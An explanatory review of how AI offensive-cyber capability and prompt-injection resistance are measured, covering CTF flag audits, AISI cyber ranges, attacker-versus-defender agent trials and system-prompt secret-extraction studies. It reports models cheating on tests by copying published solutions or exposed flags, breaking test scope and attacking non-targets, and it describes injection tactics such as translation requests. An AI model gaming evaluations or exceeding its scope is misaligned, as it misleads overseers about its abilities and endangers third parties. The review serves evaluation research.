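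Finding a string in a log is easy, but deciding what counts as genuine exploitation takes judgement. The researchers had two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, assess the attempts independently. The main results use Claude's assessments. People reviewed all 127 flags that had first appeared in a model's reasoning.

The models retrieved 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of them, there was an executed attack in the log. For another 10.9%, the model had worked out the flag through reasoning that human reviewers accepted. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, although ordinary scoring gives them full credit. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench.

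Most of the unsupported flags had been left in view. In 151 cases the agent came across the flag without demonstrating an attack, and in 17 the model recalled the answer or looked it up. Writing new puzzles prevents models from remembering old answers, but it doesn't help if the new puzzles also leave their flags in view.

Removing a few badly made puzzles wouldn't solve the problem either, because only five exposed their flags to all six models. In 40.3% of the 196 puzzles where at least one model retrieved the flag, some captures followed an executed attack and others did not. The same puzzle can therefore test one model's skill at breaking in while exposing the flag to another.

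When the researchers counted only executed attacks, every model's score fell by 17.4–22.6%, apparently meaning percentage points, since the stricter rule removes 27.1% of all flags. The models' order also changed. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.60 across all the puzzles, where 1 would mean an identical order, and ranged from −0.06 on Hack The Box to 0.88 on Cybench. With only six models, a few flags can change the order, so the result is mainly a reason not to read much into small differences in score.

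The stricter rule also unnecessarily excludes valid derivations. A model that deciphers a message by reasoning has solved the puzzle, even if it never ran an attack. All six models did something like this in one reverse-engineering puzzle. If derivations count, about one flag in six remains doubtful.

In two attempts that Milner and colleagues describe in detail, the test was broken. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to download a program from a server it couldn't reach. It then described the puzzle as "well-known" and produced the correct flag from its reasoning. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it was supposed to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. Both attempts would have counted as successes even though neither model could have attacked its target.

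Simple checks would not have caught most of the unsupported flags. A detector that searched for suspicious commands marked 29.0% of them and 28.2% of the flags backed by an executed attack, so it barely distinguished the two groups. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or reveal a flag that someone left in plain view. This supports Kirgis and colleagues' argument that evaluators should read the logs.

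The audit depends heavily on its AI judges. Security researchers re-examined 92 attempts without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" verdicts but only 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" verdicts. At the lower rate, about 20 of the 151 exposed flags would belong in another category. Claude Opus 4.8 was both a contestant and a judge, so the researchers added a judge from another company. Neither judge had a reference solution. The researchers concede that even a human reviewer can't always tell an attack from a shortcut on trivial puzzles.

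The percentages may not apply to other test conditions. The median model in this experiment retrieved 36% of the Cybench flags, whereas Anthropic reported a perfect score for Mythos Preview. The agent program, the budget and the unreachable targets may all have contributed to the gap. The audit therefore can't show how many of Mythos Preview's flags were earned.

### Old puzzles, new puzzles and web search

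Human contestants face new puzzles, but AI tests usually reuse old ones, often after people have published the solutions. A model may have seen a solution during training or may find one online during the test. Lee and colleagues studied both possibilities.

They first ran two agent programs, each with three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), on 180 old puzzles from NYU CTF Bench and on new puzzles in five live contests in 2025. Each agent had three attempts at a puzzle, with about $3 for each. In the live contests, the agents shared one team account, and only the first correct flag for each puzzle reached the organisers, to avoid distorting the contests. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones.

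The live puzzles may have been harder. Difficulty ratings from the website CTFtime suggest that the two groups were about equally hard, but Lee and colleagues consider the ratings coarse and their own result only suggestive. They also told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the puzzles, which lowered the average on the old set from 13.6% to 9.7%. But the instruction ruled out "any pre-trained knowledge", so it may have discouraged the models from using ordinary expertise as well as memorised answers.

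The three models finished in the same order on both sets, so scores on an old set may be inflated and still rank models correctly. The 6.3% is also a poor estimate of what newer models can do. GPT-5 placed 25th against human teams in a contest where no published solutions were available to copy.

When Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER, its success rate on the old puzzles rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying a flag directly. In one case, the agent installed a software package that was published with the benchmark and contained all the answers, then read the flag from it.

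Newer models do this too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web access and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles, without forbidding them to look up answers. All but one cheated, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, only two of them without cheating.

Earlier estimates were much lower. CAISI found cheating in about 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and a study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful attempts, or 3.4%. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for the solution to a particular puzzle, even if it found nothing useful. They also gave the agents search tools, which D-CIPHER lacks in its standard form. That lack probably helps explain why Milner and colleagues found so few looked-up answers.

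A model that cheats may still be able to solve the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 puzzles, but only eight of them without cheating. After Kouremetis and colleagues added a short instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20, all without cheating. Each model tried each puzzle only once under each instruction, and chance could change a result by about four puzzles. The rise from eight to 20 is far larger than that. Averaged across the models, the share of puzzles solved without cheating rose from 26.1% to 36.0%.

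Evaluators who discard every doubtful flag may therefore underestimate a model, which Vaccaro and colleagues argue can be the more dangerous mistake in safety testing. Repeating the test with the shortcut closed gives better evidence than accepting or discarding the flag.

### Whether a shortcut counts as hacking

Real attackers don't have to use the intended route, so finding a shortcut could be a hacking skill. Lee and colleagues point out that human contestants normally start by searching the web for relevant techniques. On this view, a model that finds an exposed flag has done what a competent intruder would do, and marking it down penalises resourcefulness.

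This is a good argument for some shortcuts. If the retailer leaves a copy of its customer table on an open server, thieves will take it without a more sophisticated attack. CAISI describes a similar case from CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. A model was supposed to use one particular flaw to make a server stop responding, but it overwhelmed the server with data instead. This is reasonable evidence that the model can disable a similar server, though poor evidence that it can exploit the flaw.

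The argument fails when the shortcut exists only because someone built a test. CAISI uses the term *solution contamination* for cases in which a model gets information that it wouldn't have in the setting the test imitates. CAISI itself had left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where agents found it. A thief attacking the retailer would find no such file and no published solution for that network. But attackers can research general techniques, and Kouremetis and colleagues did not count such research as cheating.

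Exposed flags are harder to classify. Some result from carelessness that a real company might also show, and others from accidents in packaging the puzzle. An evaluator can use a log to trace where the flag came from, but still has to judge whether a real target would contain the same weakness.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has another reason for treating shortcuts separately. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that AISI's tasks require hacking, but only within a defined scope and set of rules, much like a penetration test. Every model AISI checked tried to break those limits at least some of the time, and some attacked systems that weren't the target. Such attempts are evidence about whether a model stays within its limits, which evaluators should report separately from whether it can break into a network. They aren't evidence that the model lacks dangerous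 skills, because a criminal wouldn't respect the limits either. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, so that successful cheating doesn't inflate them.

### Training on captured flags

Shortcuts could have lasting effects when developers train models on successful attempts. Milner and colleagues give the example of CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 automatically generated puzzles (Zhuo et al., 2025). Zhuo and colleagues trained agents on 486 successful attempts and improved their scores by as much as 11.6 percentage points. According to Milner and colleagues, a correct flag was enough to verify an attempt, and nobody examined how the agent had obtained it. If some agents had found exposed flags instead of breaking in, the training would have taught models to look for exposed flags as well as to break into systems.

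Milner and colleagues' percentages come from other puzzles and models, so they can't show how many of the 486 attempts used shortcuts. The improvement may be entirely genuine. A higher score on another flag-based test wouldn't show whether it is, because a model that had learned to look for exposed flags would also score higher. To find out, researchers would have to audit the training attempts or test the trained model on puzzles without such shortcuts.

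AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. That is consistent with Milner and colleagues' concern, but AISI did not test whether training on unchecked flags makes models cheat more.

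## What simulated networks add and leave out

A contest puzzle usually gives a model one target with one known kind of flaw. In a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks, the model has to find a way across many machines. The online retailer's database might sit alone on a server with a faulty login page in a puzzle, but in a range it would sit behind a web shop, employees' computers, a backup server and administrators' machines. An attacker could spend hours on the backup server, find nothing and have to start again elsewhere.

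### Why AISI stopped relying on puzzles

AISI's early cyber tests were mostly CTF puzzles, some adapted from public contests and others written to order. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained why the institute was moving to ranges. Hundreds of people had already tried the public puzzles, so AISI could compare a model with human contestants at no cost. But the solutions were online, and the puzzles resembled few of the networks AISI worried about.

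Most of the simulated networks ran only on Linux servers, while company networks are full of Windows machines. They contained a handful of small software environments at most, and each could usually reach all the others, so an attacker could map everything with one quick scan. They also had hardly any false trails. Ghanem pointed out that much of a real intrusion is too boring to put in a contest, because it consists of patiently working out what is connected to what. He thought evaluators could probably learn the most about how models differ from people by studying this work.

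Ghanem also wanted tests to include the defenders that contests leave out, and said the first thing he would want to check was probably whether a model could avoid a monitoring system. He wanted tests to measure outcomes other than finding a string, such as whether the attacker had copied data out of the network or changed how industrial equipment behaved.

Ghanem acknowledged that designers could add any of these features to a puzzle. AISI chose to build whole networks instead, and found that existing ranges didn't suit its purpose. Many train people to recognise one weakness, so they offer little else to try. Software can generate ranges by combining standard weaknesses, but these lack the connections of a real company's network, where a document on one machine may describe the layout of another part. Most of the engineers who could build better ranges are busy defending real networks.

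A range also allows partial credit. Designers can place checkpoints along the route and record how many the attacker passes, which keeps some of the information that a yes-or-no check loses. A model that reached an employee's computer at the retailer would score higher than one that never got past the web shop. The scores still need careful reading, because one checkpoint may take five minutes and the next a day.

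Ghanem's main argument was that ranges let evaluators represent the systems they worry about "rather than relying on proxies as much". A range is a better proxy for a company than a single server is, but it is still a proxy, because someone has to decide what to simulate and what counts as success.

### The Last Ones and its planted route

AISI's best-known early range is The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The designers deliberately left a route through it. The attack has 32 steps and takes human experts about 20 hours, according to gentic.news, which attributes the estimate to AISI.

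Long chains are hard even for an attacker who is good at each step. A model with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and only one try at each, would finish the whole attack about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. Real attackers can retry, so these figures only illustrate why a model could do well on separate puzzles and still fail on a range.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, which no publicly released model had done before. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten. Chance could easily produce that gap with so few attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, with two successes in ten according to gentic.news and three in ten according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version of Mythos Preview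 was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Evaluators who plant a route into a simulated network know that the network can be broken into, so when a model fails, they can rule out the explanation that there was no way in. Success is harder to generalize to other networks. A model that completes The Last Ones has shown that it can follow a long route that someone left open, and a company that follows good security practice may not have such a route.

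### Zero Energy, where nobody planted a way in

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, built to test whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company that also sells *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

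*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives details from AISI's technical report. The simulated company's Windows systems form three separately administered groups, for corporate work, network management and research. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems.

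Their objective was to gain control of the research group's Windows machines by retrieving a scrambled form of its main administrator's password. Like a contest flag, this is a secret string that software can check, but an intruder who retrieved it from a real company could use it to take over the research systems. The proxy is therefore much closer to the harm than a flag, which is worthless outside the contest. It still does not require finding the valuable research, copying it out and getting away, and AISI lists the narrow goal among the test's limitations.

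AISI gave the models this objective and no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra achieved it in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed in every run.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) gives the same medians in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline's figure is for the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

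These results are very reliable. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Twenty-three successful runs on one range are good evidence about that range, but they don't show how reliable the results would be on other networks.

The result also avoids the main doubt about captured flags, which is that a model may have remembered a published solution. Zero Energy was new, so no published solution existed, and AISI kept the models off the internet throughout. AISI found that both Astra models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools, which it had never seen in its earlier ranges. A model that was only repeating familiar techniques would be unlikely to do this.

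### What made the attack easier, and what made it harder

Safeguards were off during the test. OpenAI's public models have safeguards that limit their help with hacking, and AISI says its results don't reflect performance with them on. Testing without them was the right choice for measuring ability, since a refusal would have looked like a failure. But the result can't show what an ordinary customer could get the public version to do.

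The lack of defenders is a more serious gap. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove the intruder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore notes that the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

Irregular tested evasion separately, and its results suggest that leaving it out of a simulated network matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on the evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although only GPT-6 Astra got through the Zero Energy network. Whatever allowed it to do so apparently did little to help it stay hidden. Irregular also reported no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two organisations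 tested different systems.

AISI also had to switch off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which makes login details harder to steal, because they didn't work well on simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both probably made the attack easier than it would have been on a fully updated network, although many real companies are also slow to install updates.

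A wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, when they should first have had to break into the company's outward-facing systems. They still had no passwords, but AISI concluded that they had effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. The error resembles the leg-ups in bank tests, but it was unintentional. The result is therefore evidence about what the models can do once inside, and much weaker evidence that they could have got in.

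Leaving out initial access is a smaller loss than it sounds. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges deliberately assumed it because attackers have many ways to get it and the institute was more interested in what happened next. CISA's red team, for example, got into the infrastructure operator through a program probably left behind after an earlier test.

The simulated company, Zero Energy, lacked some things that can make a real company easier to attack: employees to deceive, cloud systems and clutter from years of forgotten projects. But it was also smaller than most company networks, so the models had less to search. AISI therefore treats its size and simplicity as making attacks easier in some ways and harder in others, and this test alone gives no good way to tell which effect is larger.

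### Why AISI treats the result as a floor

Despite these limitations, AISI says readers should treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". It reasons that better elicitation, meaning more effort to draw out a model's best performance, might have improved the results. This could have included better agent software, a larger budget or a human guide. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and the models worked offline, unlike most attackers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it had earlier given agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools, but tightened its controls after agents acted against real people during a test.

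GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all twelve attempts. This perfect score doesn't show whether the model was only just able to complete it reliably or could have completed something ten times harder.

The models' measured performance on Zero Energy is a lower bound on what they can do there and on similar undefended networks, because more effort by the evaluators could only raise it. That doesn't make it a lower bound on what they would achieve against a company with a security team, because defenders could reduce their performance, perhaps to zero.

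The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) nevertheless concludes that AI progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Results from one range can't establish that for every kind of network. But an organisation deciding whether to improve its defences needs less proof than a researcher claiming to have measured the danger, and would be unwise to wait for a test that exactly reproduced its own network.

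### What happens when someone fights back

Few published experiments include an active defender in the simulated network. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) reports 20 experiments in which one AI agent attacked and another defended. Their main purpose was to test whether agents could imitate known government-linked hacking groups, but the results are also relevant to defence.

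The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to behave like one of five groups. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model specialised in security. Each defender had 30 minutes to strengthen the network before the attack began, then watched for intruders and tried to shut them out. A session lasted about six hours. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the attacker gained control of a whole Windows domain or took over at least three machines.

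All ten attacks on a simulated company network succeeded, while all ten on a simulated military network failed or ended in stalemate. Changing the hacking group or the defender did not alter this pattern.

The attackers may have failed on the military network because they had too little time, rather than because of the defenders. In the researchers' earlier work, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours to compromise a military range fully and about four hours to compromise a company one. An attacker with less than six hours might well have failed on the military network even if nobody had defended it. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of ideas and begun repeating themselves long before time ran out. That shows that the attackers were stuck, but not that the defenders were the reason, and the experiment included no undefended runs for comparison.

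The earlier study did make that comparison and, as Balassone and colleagues summarise it, found that adding AI defenders lowered attackers' success rates by 0–55%. That range is too wide to predict what would happen if AISI added defenders to Zero Energy, especially since the Astra models are newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

Defenders' tools can create new openings for attackers. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's machine-management software and used it to control the machines. An evaluator who installs security tools to make a range more realistic may therefore also help the attacker.

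The researchers have a commercial interest in this subject. Several work for Alias Robotics, which made alias2-mini and supplies it to organisations defending their networks. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which provided both simulated networks. The finding that alias2-mini did as well as a leading general model favours Alias Robotics, but the experiment is poorly suited to comparing the models because the outcome seems to have depended on the network, whichever model was defending.

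An AI defender is also a doubtful substitute for a security team. It can read every alert as it arrives, whereas nobody at the organisation CISA attacked looked at an alert about malicious files. But people can phone a colleague to ask whether a strange login was theirs. Results against AI defenders may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well human defenders would do.

### Five months to build, solved at first use

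AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. When AISI announced the results, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Some news coverage contrasted the five months with the five hours the model took to pass it. As Thesis9 points out, that compares building a test with passing it, so it can't show how much faster the model is than a human attacker.

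The difficulty with Zero Energy is that the strongest models saturated it immediately. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, so success rate can't distinguish them. Time and cost still can, because GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and about 40% of the money. That difference matters when estimating how many networks an attacker could afford to try.

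GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%, so the simulations were already too easy to distinguish the two models. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. This result may exaggerate the gap between them, as AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

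Partial credit could show whether GPT-5.6 Sol came close, but it is harder to award without a planted route. The designers of The Last Ones could count 32 steps because they had laid them out. Nobody can list the steps of an unknown route in advance, although evaluators can still record broader milestones, such as which groups of machines the model entered. Success is more meaningful without a planted route, but failure is less informative because the network may not contain a route at all. The Astra models' success showed that Zero Energy does contain one, so later failures on it will be easier to interpret.

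The speed of progress since April is also hard to quantify, because AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in cyber capability, and completing a better-defended network with no planted route is strong evidence of one.

Evaluators can sometimes make a saturated test useful again by changing its contents. *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, a company blog post, reports that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the original ExploitBench but scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from software flaws of the previous three months. Newer flaws are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, though they may also be harder. Rebuilding a simulated network takes more work than replacing a list of flaws, and the builders have to guess what models will be able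 to do by the time the network is ready.

AISI plans to test models from other developers on Zero Energy. The next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If the Astra models succeed from the inside but struggle from the outside, AISI will again be able to use the range to measure progress among the strongest models.

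## Secret strings and attack success rates in tests of language models

In a cyber range the model is the attacker, but in many other tests it is the target, and the tester tries to make it misbehave. The online retailer, for example, might run a customer-service chatbot and worry that someone will talk it into revealing other customers' addresses. A tester can give the chatbot a marker, such as a random string of letters, tell it to keep the marker secret, and then try to make it reveal the marker. The attack succeeds if the string appears in the chatbot's output.

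For a chatbot, testers usually put the marker in the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. For an agent, they can put it in an email or bank record that the agent reads while working, and the attack succeeds if the agent passes the marker on to the attacker.

The main attack in these tests is *prompt injection*, which means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat (direct injection) or hide them in a web page or file that the model will read (indirect injection). *Jailbreaking* means getting a model to produce harmful content that its developer trained it to refuse. A secret string is harmless, so retrieving one is evidence about prompt injection but little evidence about jailbreaking.

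### One secret code and 363 models

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) ran this test on 363 entries from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. Earlier studies of the same kind covered between two and ten models. In the project, called Nevan, each model received the same system prompt, which contained a 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form.

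A human researcher steered the attacker, an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agent could change its approach after a refusal, switch languages and hold long conversations. Software searched every reply for the exact code and blanked it out before the agent saw the reply, so the agent learned only whether an attempt had worked.

Of the 363 models, 296 (82%) leaked the code, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model behind the attacker. Another 17 couldn't be tested with text, and the remaining 50 answered but never leaked it.

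The 82% figure covers one catalogue on one date. OpenRouter listed four versions of GPT-4o, and all four leaked the code, so counting each model family once would give a different figure. The models also faced different numbers of attempts, because the agent stopped working on a model once it leaked the code. A model that leaked after the first message therefore counts the same as one that leaked after many attempts. The researchers didn't repeat attempts, so they can't estimate how often any model would leak. French accounts for 119 of the captures, but the agent tried French first, so the researchers can't determine which language works best.

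The 50 models that held out include many of the newest, such as Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Late in the campaign the researcher steered the agent through the remaining models, and about 2,700 conversations produced only one capture, which is a sign of resistance. But resistance didn't rise steadily with each release, since GPT-5 held out while the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 leaked.

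According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, a capture proves that the model gave the code to a user in at least one conversation. They infer that the model put a user's request above its developer's instruction at least once. They don't treat a capture as evidence that the model would leak a credit card number or produce harmful content, or as evidence about other models, even from the same company.

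A failed attempt to extract the code is weaker evidence than a successful one, because other attempts might succeed. The researchers concede that a model that withstood the pressure that made the others reveal the code probably follows its developer's instructions more firmly. But checking for an exact match may miss some failures, because it doesn't detect a code that a model reveals in part or in disguise. The researchers did not count one partial leak from a MiMo model.

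The inference about ranking goes slightly beyond the evidence. Many captures came from requests to translate or rephrase the instructions, and a model that copies the code into a translation may have failed to recognize that this reveals the code. The secret is revealed either way, but a developer trying to fix the problem would want to know whether that was the cause.

The distinction doesn't affect the researchers' advice that developers keep secrets out of system prompts. A secret needs to leak only once, so a single capture is enough to support that advice.

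### What carried over from Tensor Trust

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues defend the game as a proxy for real applications by writing that others have "externally validated" it. They cite *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) as finding that attacks from a similar game also worked on deployed applications, but that paper supports a weaker claim.

Tensor Trust was an online game about robbing banks. Each player wrote instructions telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to say "access granted" only to someone who entered the right code, and other players tried to get that response without the code. Players submitted more than 126,000 attacks, and Toyer and colleagues then tried some of the strategies on public chatbots and writing assistants.

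The researchers tested jailbreaking by adapting attacks from the game to request a joke about the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, which the chatbots had refused to tell. They chose three attacks that had already shown promise on one request, then tried each on three chatbots with ten wordings. One attack worked reliably on all three. The other two did no better than a block of irrelevant text. To get seriously dangerous content, the researchers had to add jailbreaking techniques by hand.

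Of the three attacks the researchers had picked as promising, one carried over, and it caused a kind of failure that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues say a capture does not measure. The experiment tested whether attacks carry over, but not whether a model that does badly in the game also does badly in a real product. Applying the Nevan results to real products would require evidence of that link.

Toyer and colleagues looked for deployed applications on which to try prompt injection. They found that they could usually override the system prompts with little effort, so the game's sophisticated attacks were unnecessary. This suggests the danger was real in 2023, but it doesn't support using the game to measure that danger.

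Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also mention studies of attacks on real applications. In one, researchers could extract the system prompts of 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT. In another, 31 of 36 commercial applications were vulnerable to prompt injection. These studies are better evidence that real products leak, but neither compared its results with scores from a game.

### Meaningless strings and sensitive data

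Developers train models to be careful with passwords, which makes a bank password different from a random code. If that training works, a model could leak the code and still protect the password.

Maldonado Romero (2026), in *PrivDrift*, compared four kinds of secret. In 1,000 scripted conversations, a user mentioned a phone number, an email address, a US social security number or a credit card number. The conversation then usually moved to other subjects, and a final message asked for the secret back, either plainly, with a reason or with urgency. Across three models, the share of replies that revealed the secret depended heavily on what it was:

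| Secret | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card number | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Social security number | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Phone number | 70.9% | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Email address | 78.2% | 57.1% | 81.1% |

All three models also appear in the Nevan catalogue, and all three leaked the meaningless code. That result was a poor guide to how they would handle credit card numbers in this second test. The comparison is rough, because the Nevan agent could keep trying new approaches, while Maldonado Romero used three fixed requests. The users had also volunteered the secrets, and the models had no instruction to guard them. Repeating a user's own phone number to them is often good service, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the absolute rates.

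Agents show a similar pattern. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) simulated a banking assistant that came across hidden instructions to email the customer's details to an attacker. Instructions to send only the password failed every time on five of the six models, while instructions to send other personal data succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

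The protection weakened when the attacker asked for several things at once. When a request asked for the password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the password in 18.75% of cases and Llama 4 in 12.5%. When it asked for the password and two other details, most of the models revealed the password at least occasionally. The exact rates matter little now because these are old models and the test used only 16 banking tasks, but the results show that a label such as "password" lowers the risk without removing it.

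A random string can also make an agent look safer than it is. *AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents with secrets such as a user's job or level of access. It reports that agents had noted the secret in memory in 93.3% of sessions where an earlier task required it, but in only 25.5% of sessions where the task did not. Once they had noted it, they leaked it more than 80% of the time in both cases. A planted string that no task uses resembles the second case, so an agent may avoid leaking it only because it never noted the string in memory.

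Tests that use a meaningless string probably overstate the risk to data that models recognise as sensitive, and may understate the risk to ordinary facts that an agent needs for its work. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues suggest repeating their test with secrets that mean something, which would settle part of the question.

### Harms with no string to match

Many harmful outputs can't be detected by searching for a fixed string. If a model helps someone write a fraudulent email, for example, a person or another AI model has to read the email and judge it. Evaluators write a *rubric*, a list of what counts as success, for the judge to apply.

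*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes from several countries tested language models for fraud and leaked information. They gave two models tasks in nine languages, had two other models judge the results, and then had people check them. For a plainly malicious task, a model passed only by refusing outright, so even partial completion counted as a failure. For a harmless task with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, a model failed if it either obeyed the instruction or refused the task.

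That second rule is sensible for anyone choosing a product, since an assistant that refuses everything is useless. But it means a low pass rate can reflect excessive caution as well as danger. In some tasks, a model could also fail because it didn't manage to use its tools.

To check the AI judges, Seah and colleagues counted how often a judge and a person disagreed about pass or fail. This measure favours the judges in two ways. The people could see the AI verdicts while making their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. And if a person thought that a model had carried out only part of a fraud while the judge thought that it had completed the fraud, this counted as agreement because both verdicts were "fail".

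### When two attack success rates can be compared

Whether software or a judge decides if an attempt succeeded, testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that the test counts as successful. Readers compare these rates to see which of two models is safer or which of two attacks is stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many such comparisons are meaningless. For a comparison to be meaningful, they argue, the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately.

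The first condition fails most simply when testers allow different numbers of tries. Suppose an attack works on 5% of tries. If a tester makes ten independent tries and counts a success when any of them works, the attack fails only if all ten fail, which has probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The reported success rate is then about 40% rather than 5%, although neither the attack nor the model has changed. An attack with success probability *p* per try succeeds at least once in *k* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

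Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how success varies between requests. The 40% figure holds only if every harmful request has the same 5% chance of success on each try. If half the requests have a 10% chance and the rest have none, a single try succeeds 5% of the time on average, but ten tries succeed for only about 33% of requests. If 5% of requests always work and the others never do, the rate stays at 5% however many times the tester tries.

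Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a well-known 2023 study, which reported that a new attack succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established one. But the new attack had 392 tries per request, while the established one was scored on a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the mismatched scoring to judging a new drug by how many patients survive two years and the old drug by how many survive three.

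They also tested how well repetition works without any attack. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model with a slightly different judge, so much of that attack's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

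Either way of counting can be appropriate, depending on how many tries the chatbot allows. The best-of-many rate is realistic if the retailer's chatbot lets anyone ask again without limit, but the single-try rate is more realistic if it locks an account after one suspicious message. The Nevan figure of 82% is a best-of-many rate, and it is harder to interpret because the number of tries differed between models.

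Comparisons can also go wrong when the requests aren't harmful, because a high success rate then mostly measures ordinary helpfulness. One of the 160 requests was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which breaks no company's rules. Ten others concerned political activities, and the study that introduced them reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one of those ten cases and that seven were borderline.

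The judge adds errors of its own. If an attack truly succeeds with probability α, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models against which an attack really works half the time. For one model, the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures, so the reported rate is 46%. For the other, it recognises 90% and miscounts 30%, and the reported rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, yet the second model looks clearly less safe.

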